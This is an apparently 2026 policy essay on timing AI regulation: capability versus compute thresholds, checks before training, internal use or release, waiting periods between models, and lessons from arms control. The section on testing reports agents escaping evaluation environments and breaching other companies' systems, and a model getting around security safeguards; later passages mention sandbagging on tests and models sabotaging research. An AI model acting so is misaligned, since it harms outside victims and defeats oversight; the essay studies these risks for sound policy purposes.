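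Modest progress could have this effect. Suppose a project has five stages, and a team using the model succeeds at each of the first four 90% of the time. At the fifth, poor judgement limits its success rate to 5%. The whole project then succeeds about 3% of the time. If a new model raises the fifth stage to 60% and improves nothing else, the project succeeds about 39% of the time, 12 times as often. The model's average score across many tests would rise only modestly.

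The risk of missing such a change is lower if "in advance" means before release than if it means before training. Anthropic's testers look for the particular weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 in earlier models, so they would probably notice if one disappeared. But they test trained models, so they would notice in time to delay a release but too late for a rule meant to apply before training. Anthropic could also answer part of Mowshowitz's complaint by publishing, before each round of tests, which results would change its mind.

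### What a trial with novices can show

Most of these tests measure knowledge or plans, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of what 153 novices could do in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial is strong evidence against assuming that a model that answers biology questions well can make a beginner capable in the laboratory. Bench work needs practical skill, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Anthropic's own testers saw the second problem with Mythos 5.1. The trial also supports reading the company's treatment of CB-1 as a precaution, since Anthropic does not claim to have proved that its models give novices this ability.

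But a result that is not statistically significant does not prove AI had no effect. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete the tasks without AI and 10% could with it, and that a trial put about 76 people in each group. The trial would fail to detect that doubling roughly four times in five. It therefore rules out a large effect on novices more convincingly than a small one, and even a small increase in the success rate could matter a great deal if many people tried.

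The result is also limited to the models that participants used. In April 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, examined pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The model beat every human expert's score on written tests of biology and biosecurity knowledge. Its results on longer tasks that it carried out itself were strong but less conclusive. These scores show that later models know more, but not whether novices would now succeed in a laboratory, because the trial called into question whether test scores predict practical success.

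The trial also does not bear directly on CB-2, which concerns trained teams. Experts can recognise a useful suggestion and already have the laboratory skills that novices lack. The most direct way to learn about newer models would be to repeat the trial with each generation and with participants at several levels of training. This would be slow, but Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months. A rule requiring such a trial before every release would either delay many models or rely on results for older ones.

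### Compute as a stand-in for capability

Because capabilities are hard to measure, legislators often use training compute instead. The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

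The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it. Releasing the weights under an open-source licence removes some of the basic documentation duties but not the duties for systemic risk. These rules therefore apply directly to the developer of a dangerous open model, unlike the Act's rules on high-risk uses.

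American measures have mostly used a threshold ten times higher.

| Measure | Training threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations | Revoked |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶ operations, plus at least $100 million in computing costs | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |

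A great advantage of compute is that a developer knows the planned figure before training. Thresholds this high also exempt the many small firms that could never afford such a run. Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer tests. An error does less harm in that role because a harmless model above the threshold just undergoes some unnecessary testing, although a dangerous one below it may get no scrutiny at all.

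Better training methods make that second error more common. Suppose a dangerous ability requires 10²⁶ operations today and a legislature sets its limit at 10²⁵. Barnett reports that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. At the slowest rate, the ability would come within the limit in about 2.1 years, and at the fastest, in about seven months. Ordinary legislation could keep up with the slower rate but hardly with the faster one.

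Developers can also improve a model by letting it work for longer after training. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that an ability that needs 10²⁶ training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ if the model can make many attempts or reason for longer. This hundredfold reduction would exceed the tenfold gap at once. At the threefold yearly rate, better training methods would take more than four years to achieve the same reduction.

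Ansari finds that the EU Act, the American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice all attach duties to the compute used to train a model and none to the compute used to run it. This omission is most serious for models with published weights, because a group with more hardware can run a released model for longer than its developer did in testing and get better results. Longer runs cost money each time, which limits casual misuse more than well-funded attacks.

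Even counting the training operations is becoming harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed runs, or the operations an earlier model performed to generate the training data. If an AI system above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, a new model that owes its abilities to that design might fall below the threshold. Regulators could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and developers would have an incentive to arrange their training to keep the count just below the limit.

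Ball warns that the threshold can also fail in the opposite direction, by coming to cover small firms. That is a reason to raise the limit, while falling compute requirements for dangerous abilities are a reason to lower it, so no single number can address both problems. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues accept that thresholds are "often imperfect but necessary" and advise legislators to provide for replacing the measure itself, as well as updating the number. They mention the number of users as one alternative, although that figure is available only after release.

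### Covering the developer instead

Because of these problems, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer entity-based rules triggered by a company's spending. Spending changes more slowly than training methods, and officials without technical expertise can understand it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue against using capability as the trigger for regulation. If duties begin only when a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look. The public relies heavily on developers to do this research, so a rule that discouraged it could leave everyone less informed. A company that is already covered because of its size gains less by not looking. This argument is strongest against a law that relies on developers' own tests, and weaker if independent testers can examine every large model.

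Company-wide rules can also deal with dangers that arise from several models together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological threats and a weaker model that has it. Each might pass its test, but together they could be dangerous. Dozens of small models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model that took far more compute to train.

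American law has precedents for regulating both individual products and whole firms. Regulators approve medicines product by product, because a drug changes little after it ships. Banks and insurers face many rules that apply to the whole firm, because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. A hosted model is more like a bank's service, since its safety depends on monitoring and safeguards that the developer can change at any time. A model with published weights resembles a medicine in this respect, because the developer can no longer change the copies that others hold. Entity-based rules are therefore harder to justify for open models after release, though they could still govern how a large developer decides whether to publish a model's weights.

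One objection is that spending is a proxy too. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that no research shows models above 10²⁶ operations to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe, but there is no such research about companies that spend more than $1 billion a year either. They accept that the law often relies on proxies, and claim that spending will remain a useful one for longer than compute will. This is probably true of companies at the frontier, but it is less convincing for those behind it, because the same progress that erodes compute thresholds also makes a given ability cheaper to develop.

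A rule based on spending may never apply to a smaller company that reproduces a dangerous ability at a fraction of the original cost and publishes the weights. This weakness matters for irreversible steps because open-weight models follow the frontier closely. Reports from the large developer that first developed the ability would at least warn the government that such a release was possible, but preventing it would require another rule. A developer abroad might also be out of reach, although capability and compute thresholds have the same problem.

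A trigger such as a $1 billion budget determines which companies are covered, but not when they must add safeguards or stop. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave those duties open and allow that some could depend on what particular models can do. A legislature could therefore use spending to decide which companies must test their models, and capability thresholds to decide what those companies must do with the results.

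California's SB 53 already combines triggers in a similar way. The law covers developers whose training compute exceeds a threshold, and their revenue determines whether they must publish and follow a safety framework. A young company with little revenue that trains one very large model is therefore exempt from the framework requirement, even if it publishes the weights of a dangerous model.

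## Which step a rule should come before: training, internal use or release

A law that selects companies by their computing use and revenue, as SB 53 does, still has to specify when those companies must act. Legislators could require a check before a company trains a model, before its own staff use the model, or before anyone outside gets it. A later check gives officials more evidence about the model but lets them prevent fewer of its effects.

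| Checkpoint | What people can still prevent or undo | What the developer knows | Who could verify compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Everything, since the model does not exist | The planned computing, the budget and earlier models' test results | Auditors who can see how the company uses its chips |
| Before internal use | Any influence on later models; the company can delete this one, though others may doubt that it has | The first test results | Evaluators working inside the company |
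| Before hosted release | Misuse by customers, but not the effects of work the model has already done for its developer | Fuller test results and some weeks of staff use | Government or independent testers |
| Before publication of weights | The spread of copies | All of this, plus customers' experience if the company hosted the model first | Government or independent testers, if they see the model in time |

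The best time for a check depends on which irreversible step legislators want to prevent. A check before release can stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it comes too late to stop an unreleased model from helping to build a more capable successor or breaking out of its test environment.

### Government access before release

The main American measure applies shortly before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

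The departments also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model still under development is covered, and to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public gets it. But even this check can come after internal use has begun. If Anthropic had given officials Mythos Preview a full 30 days before announcing access for partners, they would have received it around March 8. By that date, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version for 12 days.

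The 30-day limit was a compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the order, argues that 30 days is probably right for a voluntary scheme, because 90 days is longer than a product cycle. The average gap between Anthropic's releases of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for example, was less than 90 days.

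Thirty days is plenty of time for automated tests of hacking skill. The order's threshold covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help people make biological weapons would fall outside it.

Outsiders cannot examine the threshold. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the framework met its August 1 deadline but that the government was keeping the benchmarks and thresholds classified. The White House also chose not to publish the framework itself, which is not classified, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. It was still unpublished by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covers or who has access to it.

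Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to score misleadingly low. That reason hardly applies to the framework's procedures. A small developer that never saw the draft has to ask whether its next model is covered, and the public cannot tell whether a company that has just released a model took part.

It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, and Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such requirements without existing statutory authority or a new law. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and events in June support that description. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) recounts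 that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Two weeks earlier, officials had used export controls to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so companies had reason to cooperate.

Informal pressure probably works best on large American companies with hosted models, whose releases are also the easiest to reverse. A foreign developer, or a small firm that wants to publish its weights, can decline without penalty under the order. If a company does take part and the tests go badly, the order gives officials no power to forbid the release. Officials would still get a warning, and defenders would have some time to repair software before attackers get the same tool. The order sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate those repairs. It also includes a use rule that directs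 the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whichever model they used.

RANE, a risk intelligence firm, objects that limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of government access to become the long-term default. A 30-day wait is fairly short compared with the 4 to 7 months by which open models trailed closed ones in AISI's cyber tests, although it would use up a seventh to a quarter of that lead. The delays need not add up across models, because a company can train a new model while officials test the last one.

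### When testing causes the harm

The incident that alarmed Amodei happened before release, when agents broke out of OpenAI's tests and hit Hugging Face (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*). It was one of several such cases in the summer of 2026. Anthropic has reported four in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House finished its framework for early access only weeks after agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

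These cases weaken the assumption that a model is harmless until somebody releases it. To find out whether a model can hack, testers have to give it tools and something to attack. If the barrier around the test fails, the test endangers other people, and a model that can copy itself to new servers could escape, perhaps permanently. A law that required more testing before release could therefore add to the danger unless it also set standards for containing the tests.

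People inside a company may see a danger well before outsiders do. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives had been warned, so a rule requiring only more tests would not have solved the problem. Someone independent of them would have needed to receive the warnings and have the power to delay the work.

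In Europe, the incidents have raised the question of whether the AI Act applies at this stage, since it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach. The Commission seems to be preparing to test that argument. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

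The exemption lets a laboratory run an experiment without first completing a product's paperwork, which is sensible if the experiment's effects stay in the laboratory. But when an agent breaks into another company's computers, the victim suffers the same loss whether or not the model is on sale. A narrower reading would keep the exemption for contained tests and withdraw it once a test affects outsiders. If the broad reading prevails, the Commission will be able to restrict a dangerous model after release but may have no authority over the tests that come before.

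### Before a model helps to build its successor

One response to a dangerous model is to keep it inside the company. Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on November 24 that staff were debating whether future frontier models should be for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

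Keeping a model internal removes some dangers, since criminals can't send it requests and nobody can download it. But thieves can still steal the weights, and the company could use the model entirely for AI research, perhaps with fewer safeguards than a public one. A law that applied only from release would never cover a model kept internal. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it has an interest in rejecting an internal-only policy, but it has recently paused general releases, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model.

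In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would apply before some internal uses of AI. The law would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

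The speed limit would be a waiting period between finishing a new frontier model and using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes Anthropic's version as experimental. The waiting period applies to each model that "advances the frontier" and restricts only research aimed at making future models more capable, so staff could presumably still use the new model for safety research.

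Such a wait delays research by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose developing the next model takes 90 days with the newest model's help, and researchers work at 80% of that speed with the previous one. In a 60-day wait they complete 48 days' worth of work, so they lose 12 days. In a 14-day wait they lose less than three. If they worked at only 50% speed with the previous model, they would lose 30 days and 7 days. The rule therefore delays research most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when outsiders most need time to examine it.

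*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a much more detailed forecasting model. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had in mind in September. The figures depend on one forecast of AI progress, but any forecast in which the older model is only slightly behind should give a similarly modest delay.

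A short wait may be more valuable as time for checking the model. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview before wide internal use lasted 24 hours. In 14 days, evaluators could look for signs that a model pursues aims of its own, before it has written any code or chosen any data for its successor. If they find such a fault then, the company can retrain or delete that one model, whereas several models later they may not know which models the fault has affected. This helps only if evaluators have access to the model during the wait and the company listens to them.

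Outsiders would find it hard to verify compliance, because internal use leaves no public trace. Evaluators with access to the company's records could see which model did what, but they would still have to judge borderline cases. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a bug in the code that trains its successor, which arguably improves future models. A company could also make many small updates and claim that none of them advances the frontier. The law would have to define what counts as advancing the frontier, as well as the moment when training ends and the wait begins.

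Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a stricter version in *How to pace the US frontier*. They work with the AI Futures Project, which also produced the forecasting model Gould and Bostock used. Under their rule, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. In December 2026, researchers would have to rely on models about as old as Mythos Preview. This would slow progress much more than a 60-day wait and postpone the point when a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its own aims. The rule would also be somewhat easier to check, since it depends on a model's age and not on whether the model advanced the frontier.

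### Who should set the pace

The gap between the wait Amodei recommends and the one Anthropic adopted supports Karpf's argument that companies should not set the pace. The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Karpf predicted something similar in September, writing that the arc of any new technology "bends toward money" and that regulation is what changes the rewards. Amodei now partly agrees, warning in his November essay against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, as Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Both therefore want binding rules, but Karpf would give the head of a leading company much less influence over what they contain.

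Trent suspects that talk of pacing protects the companies already in front. That objection doesn't fit the waiting period well, because the rule applies to models that advance the frontier and so mainly delays the leader. A company six months behind might never have to wait. The objection applies more to auditing and embedded evaluators if the law also covers small developers, since large companies can more easily afford them.

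Antitrust law could prevent companies from agreeing on a common waiting period, because it restricts agreements among competitors to hold back their products. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A waiting period required by law would largely avoid the problem, because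 companies would not need to agree with one another. Anthropic's 14-day period also avoids it, but rivals don't have to follow it.

### Before and during training

Before training, there is no model to steal, misuse or delete, but there is also none to test. A delay at this point is still useful if the company spends it on work that does not depend on the model's abilities. Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. The Straits Times reports that during the delay the company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also moved more than 100 staff to safety work during the delay, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Better security reduces the risk of theft or escape whatever the next model can do.

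Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, and that the company will extend it if safety and security are not good enough by January. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed training its most powerful models in September because, Lotz reports, an internal model had got around security safeguards to gain unauthorised access to the internet. A legislature could require that a serious escape automatically stop further training until someone outside the company has examined the cause. The trigger would be an event that has already happened, so nobody would need to forecast the next model's abilities.

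Outsiders have difficulty assessing voluntary delays. Anthropic said earlier in 2026 that an industry-wide pause would need participation from the leading laboratories and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician interviewed in the same article, doubted that the company wanted to slow down. A delay of at least six weeks is some evidence against that view, but only the company knows how ready it was to start in November.

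California's November 2026 recommendations call for independent testing at every stage of a model's life, and for the state to have emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap recursive self-improvement. None of this is law yet. Shutdown powers would be especially useful during training, because developers save snapshots as they go and can resume from the latest one. A false alarm would mainly mean idle chips and lost time. A cap on recursive self-improvement would be harder to apply, since officials would first need a way to measure how much of the research AI was doing.

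Congress could override state rules like these. According to Lotz, Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Legislators have long argued over whether federal law should block state rules on AI. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which makes new federal rules more likely, although Stanton thinks the White House may be unreceptive. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Such a limit would be a capability threshold that barred further development.

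Lifland and colleagues describe four options in more detail. They claim the US government could impose a simple version almost immediately, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

| Option | What companies would have to do | What auditors would check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their computing to run models for outside customers | That no computing goes to training |
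| Computing quotas | Use at least, say, 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | How each company divides its computing |
| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training some months ago | Which models do AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the estimated risk below a maximum, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | The evidence that the company's work is safe |

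They would start with the simplest option, then adopt either computing quotas or the rule on older models, and work towards the risk limit. The quotas are the most clearly suited to a check before training. With the example figures, only 5% of a company's computing would remain for unpublished work on more capable models. Auditors could check how the company divided its computing without knowing anything about the next model. They also would not have to decide what counts as safety research. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% set aside for that research, and it would not want to give its rivals useful advances.

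Better training methods would gradually weaken the quotas. Barnett's low estimate is that these methods improve threefold each year, so after one year the remaining 5% would achieve as much as 15% does now. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the most capable models regularly and adjust the quotas. That would bring back some of the difficulties of capability tests, but an error in one test would change a percentage instead of determining whether a particular model was judged safe.

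The risk limit is their ideal, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods and let them move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. They admit that it depends on subjective estimates, which an incompetent or malicious government could misuse. A legislature that adopted the example figure of a 1% risk every month would also be accepting about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year.

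All four options face the objection that American restraint would let China win. Lifland and colleagues reply that restraint would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to imitate and less advanced methods to steal. This reply is strongest if Chinese progress depends heavily on American work. It does little to address the worry that Chinese laboratories can make discoveries on their own, and a long American pause would give them more time to do so.

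The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of protection. A company's own controls should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and stop the model from hacking systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess them independently. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

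The accord covers an earlier stage than the June order, and its wording on hacking closely matches the summer's incidents. But it contains no threshold or waiting period and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. If an auditor found the controls failing during a training run, the company would decide under the accord whether to stop.

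## What arms control shows about setting limits in advance

Some weapons agreements, unlike the White House accord, bind states in advance to limits that outsiders can often check. These agreements include both use rules and limits on what a weapon can do. Negotiators have often chosen between the two based on what each side could observe.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is mainly a use rule. It counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose.

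The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention could hardly have banned the chemicals themselves. Waterworks disinfect with chlorine, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War, and ink makers use a chemical that is one step away from mustard gas. Judging chemicals by their intended use also covers poisons that are invented later. The Novichok nerve agents were not on the convention's lists until 2020, but using them as weapons was already illegal.

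Inspectors can't see what a chemical is intended for, so the convention adds criteria they can measure. It sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the strictest list contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total. For the most lenient list, a state must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a listed chemical in a year. Inspectors can send samples to designated laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests. A state can also request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another country, though none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

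Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later attributed several chlorine attacks to its air force. Nobody could have taken away all of Syria's chlorine, because its towns needed it to treat their water. The ban on using chlorine as a weapon helped investigators name the culprit but could not prevent the attacks. Similarly, a ban on computer break-ins does not disable a published AI model that can help carry them out.

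### Limits with a number

A use rule is even weaker when the permitted and forbidden activities look the same. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Engineers had also proposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. The U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty* notes that a device for this work is essentially the same as a weapon. Exempting peaceful explosions would therefore have created a loophole, and a companion treaty in 1976 applied the same limit to each one.

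The choice of 150 kilotons was partly political. President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted their summit to produce an agreement. A limit that high let both countries continue most of their testing and mainly hindered work on larger warheads.

Each country checked the other's tests from a distance by measuring seismic waves. But explosions of the same size produce stronger waves in some kinds of rock than in others. In the 1980s the US government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, while many seismologists thought the government had misjudged the rock at the Soviet test site. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, partly with cables buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cables at a speed that indicated the yield. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with leading to ratification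 in December 1990, 16 years after the signing. The two sides therefore had to agree on how to measure explosions as well as on a numerical limit.

Disagreement over inspections had shaped an earlier treaty. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were divided on a complete nuclear test ban only by how many inspections each could make on the other's territory every year. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and the United States wanted at least seven. They never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without inspectors, but left underground tests legal.

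The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that seven industrial countries announced in 1987, restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kg at least 300 km. The founders took 500 kg as the weight of a fairly crude nuclear warhead and 300 km as the shortest strategically useful range in a compact region. No international inspectors check compliance. Each member applies the limit through its own export licences and has to consider whether a buyer could extend a missile's range by reducing its payload.

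Manufacturers have designed missiles with ranges just below the limit. Russia advertised the export version of its Iskander missile with a range of 280 km, and the Indian-Russian BrahMos originally had a stated range of 290 km. The limit also covered large surveillance drones, which were not the main reason for it. In 2020 the US government decided to treat slower drones more leniently.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a threshold of 8 kg of plutonium to set how large a loss its inspectors must be able to detect. This is roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. It is a little more than the 6 kg or so in the Nagasaki bomb because some material is lost in manufacturing. A state can own tonnes of plutonium under inspection. Inspectors aim to detect a loss within about a month, because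 a state could turn separated plutonium into bomb parts in weeks.

To find missing plutonium, inspectors compare the operator's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to monitor material they cannot keep measuring. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kg each, so bookkeeping alone is not enough at large plants. Critics consider the 8 kg figure too high because a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

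The limits on yield and missile range resemble capability thresholds because they restrict what a weapon can do. The plutonium figure is closer to a compute threshold because it measures an input. That figure has lasted for decades because physics sets the minimum amount of plutonium a bomb needs. Nobody has found a similar minimum for the computing required for a dangerous AI model, and the amount needed keeps falling as training methods improve.

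### Blinding lasers and multiple warheads

In October 1995, states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Few armies had such weapons, although a Chinese company was already offering a portable one for sale. The ban forbids states to use these lasers in war or transfer them to anyone, but allows soldiers to use other lasers to measure distances or guide bombs.

Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, who have studied why some weapons agreements last and others collapse, point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the laser ban depends on what the designers intended and sets no limit on power. The negotiators therefore did not have to predict how lasers would develop. Earlier negotiators had guessed wrong about poison gas. Before the First World War, European powers outlawed gas released from projectiles, so Germany could claim to be within the rules when it released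 chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915.

States acted too late on missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The United States first flight-tested them in August 1968. Before then, a ban on testing would have been fairly easy to check, because radar could track several warheads separating in flight, and neither side would have trusted an untested system. Once the tests had succeeded, limits became harder to check, because a missile with three warheads looked much like a missile with one unless someone removed the nose cone.

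Some American senators asked for a halt to the tests, but the government continued them. In 1970 it proposed banning both tests and deployment, with on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union would not accept. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment but not tests, which would have let it catch up with American technology. Neither proposal succeeded, and the United States deployed its first such missiles that year. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s.

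Later negotiators had to use a cruder counting rule. Under a treaty signed in 1979, every missile of a type that had ever been tested with multiple warheads counted as carrying them, even if it carried only one. In 1993 the two countries agreed to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but that treaty never took effect. After the tests, neither country could verify a ban without going onto the other's territory, though the tests were not strictly irreversible, since both countries could have dismantled the missiles.

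These cases differ in more than timing. Lamberth and Scharre think that a limit's success depends on how desirable and how feasible it is. States resist limits on weapons of high military value, even when those weapons have terrible effects. That is why most states gave up chemical weapons while the nuclear powers kept their far more destructive nuclear weapons. A limit is feasible when it is clear, when states can comply and check on each other, and when only a few states have to agree.

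Armies had other ways to get most of what blinding lasers offered, while putting multiple warheads on each missile let a country hit many more targets without building more missiles. An earlier proposal on warheads would have been easier to verify, but the two governments might still have rejected it.

Bans can be easier to agree on early, before armies rely on the weapon. Lamberth and Scharre list several early bans that they count as successes, including those on biological weapons and on nuclear weapons in space. The biological weapons ban is a poor model for AI. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years, and the convention had no inspectors to discover it. The early agreement is encouraging, but a ban on something useful and easy to hide also needs a way to catch violations.

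For AI, the closest equivalent of a flight test is a large training run, since a finished model is much easier to hide. Lamberth and Scharre likewise conclude that controlling access through computing is most effective during training. But other countries could observe a flight test by radar, while satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

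States may also have less time than they had with missiles. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations. They add that a company's decision about whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. In 1968, by contrast, the government that ordered the missile tests could also have agreed to a ban.

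### A treaty to limit AI training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft a full treaty modelled on arms-control agreements. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods could lead to human extinction, and they want to postpone it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

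They would rather limit capabilities directly, but the draft uses compute as a stand-in.

| Activity | Level | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model that already exists | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² operations | Needs advance approval, with inspectors present |
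| Small-scale training | Below 10²² operations | Free |
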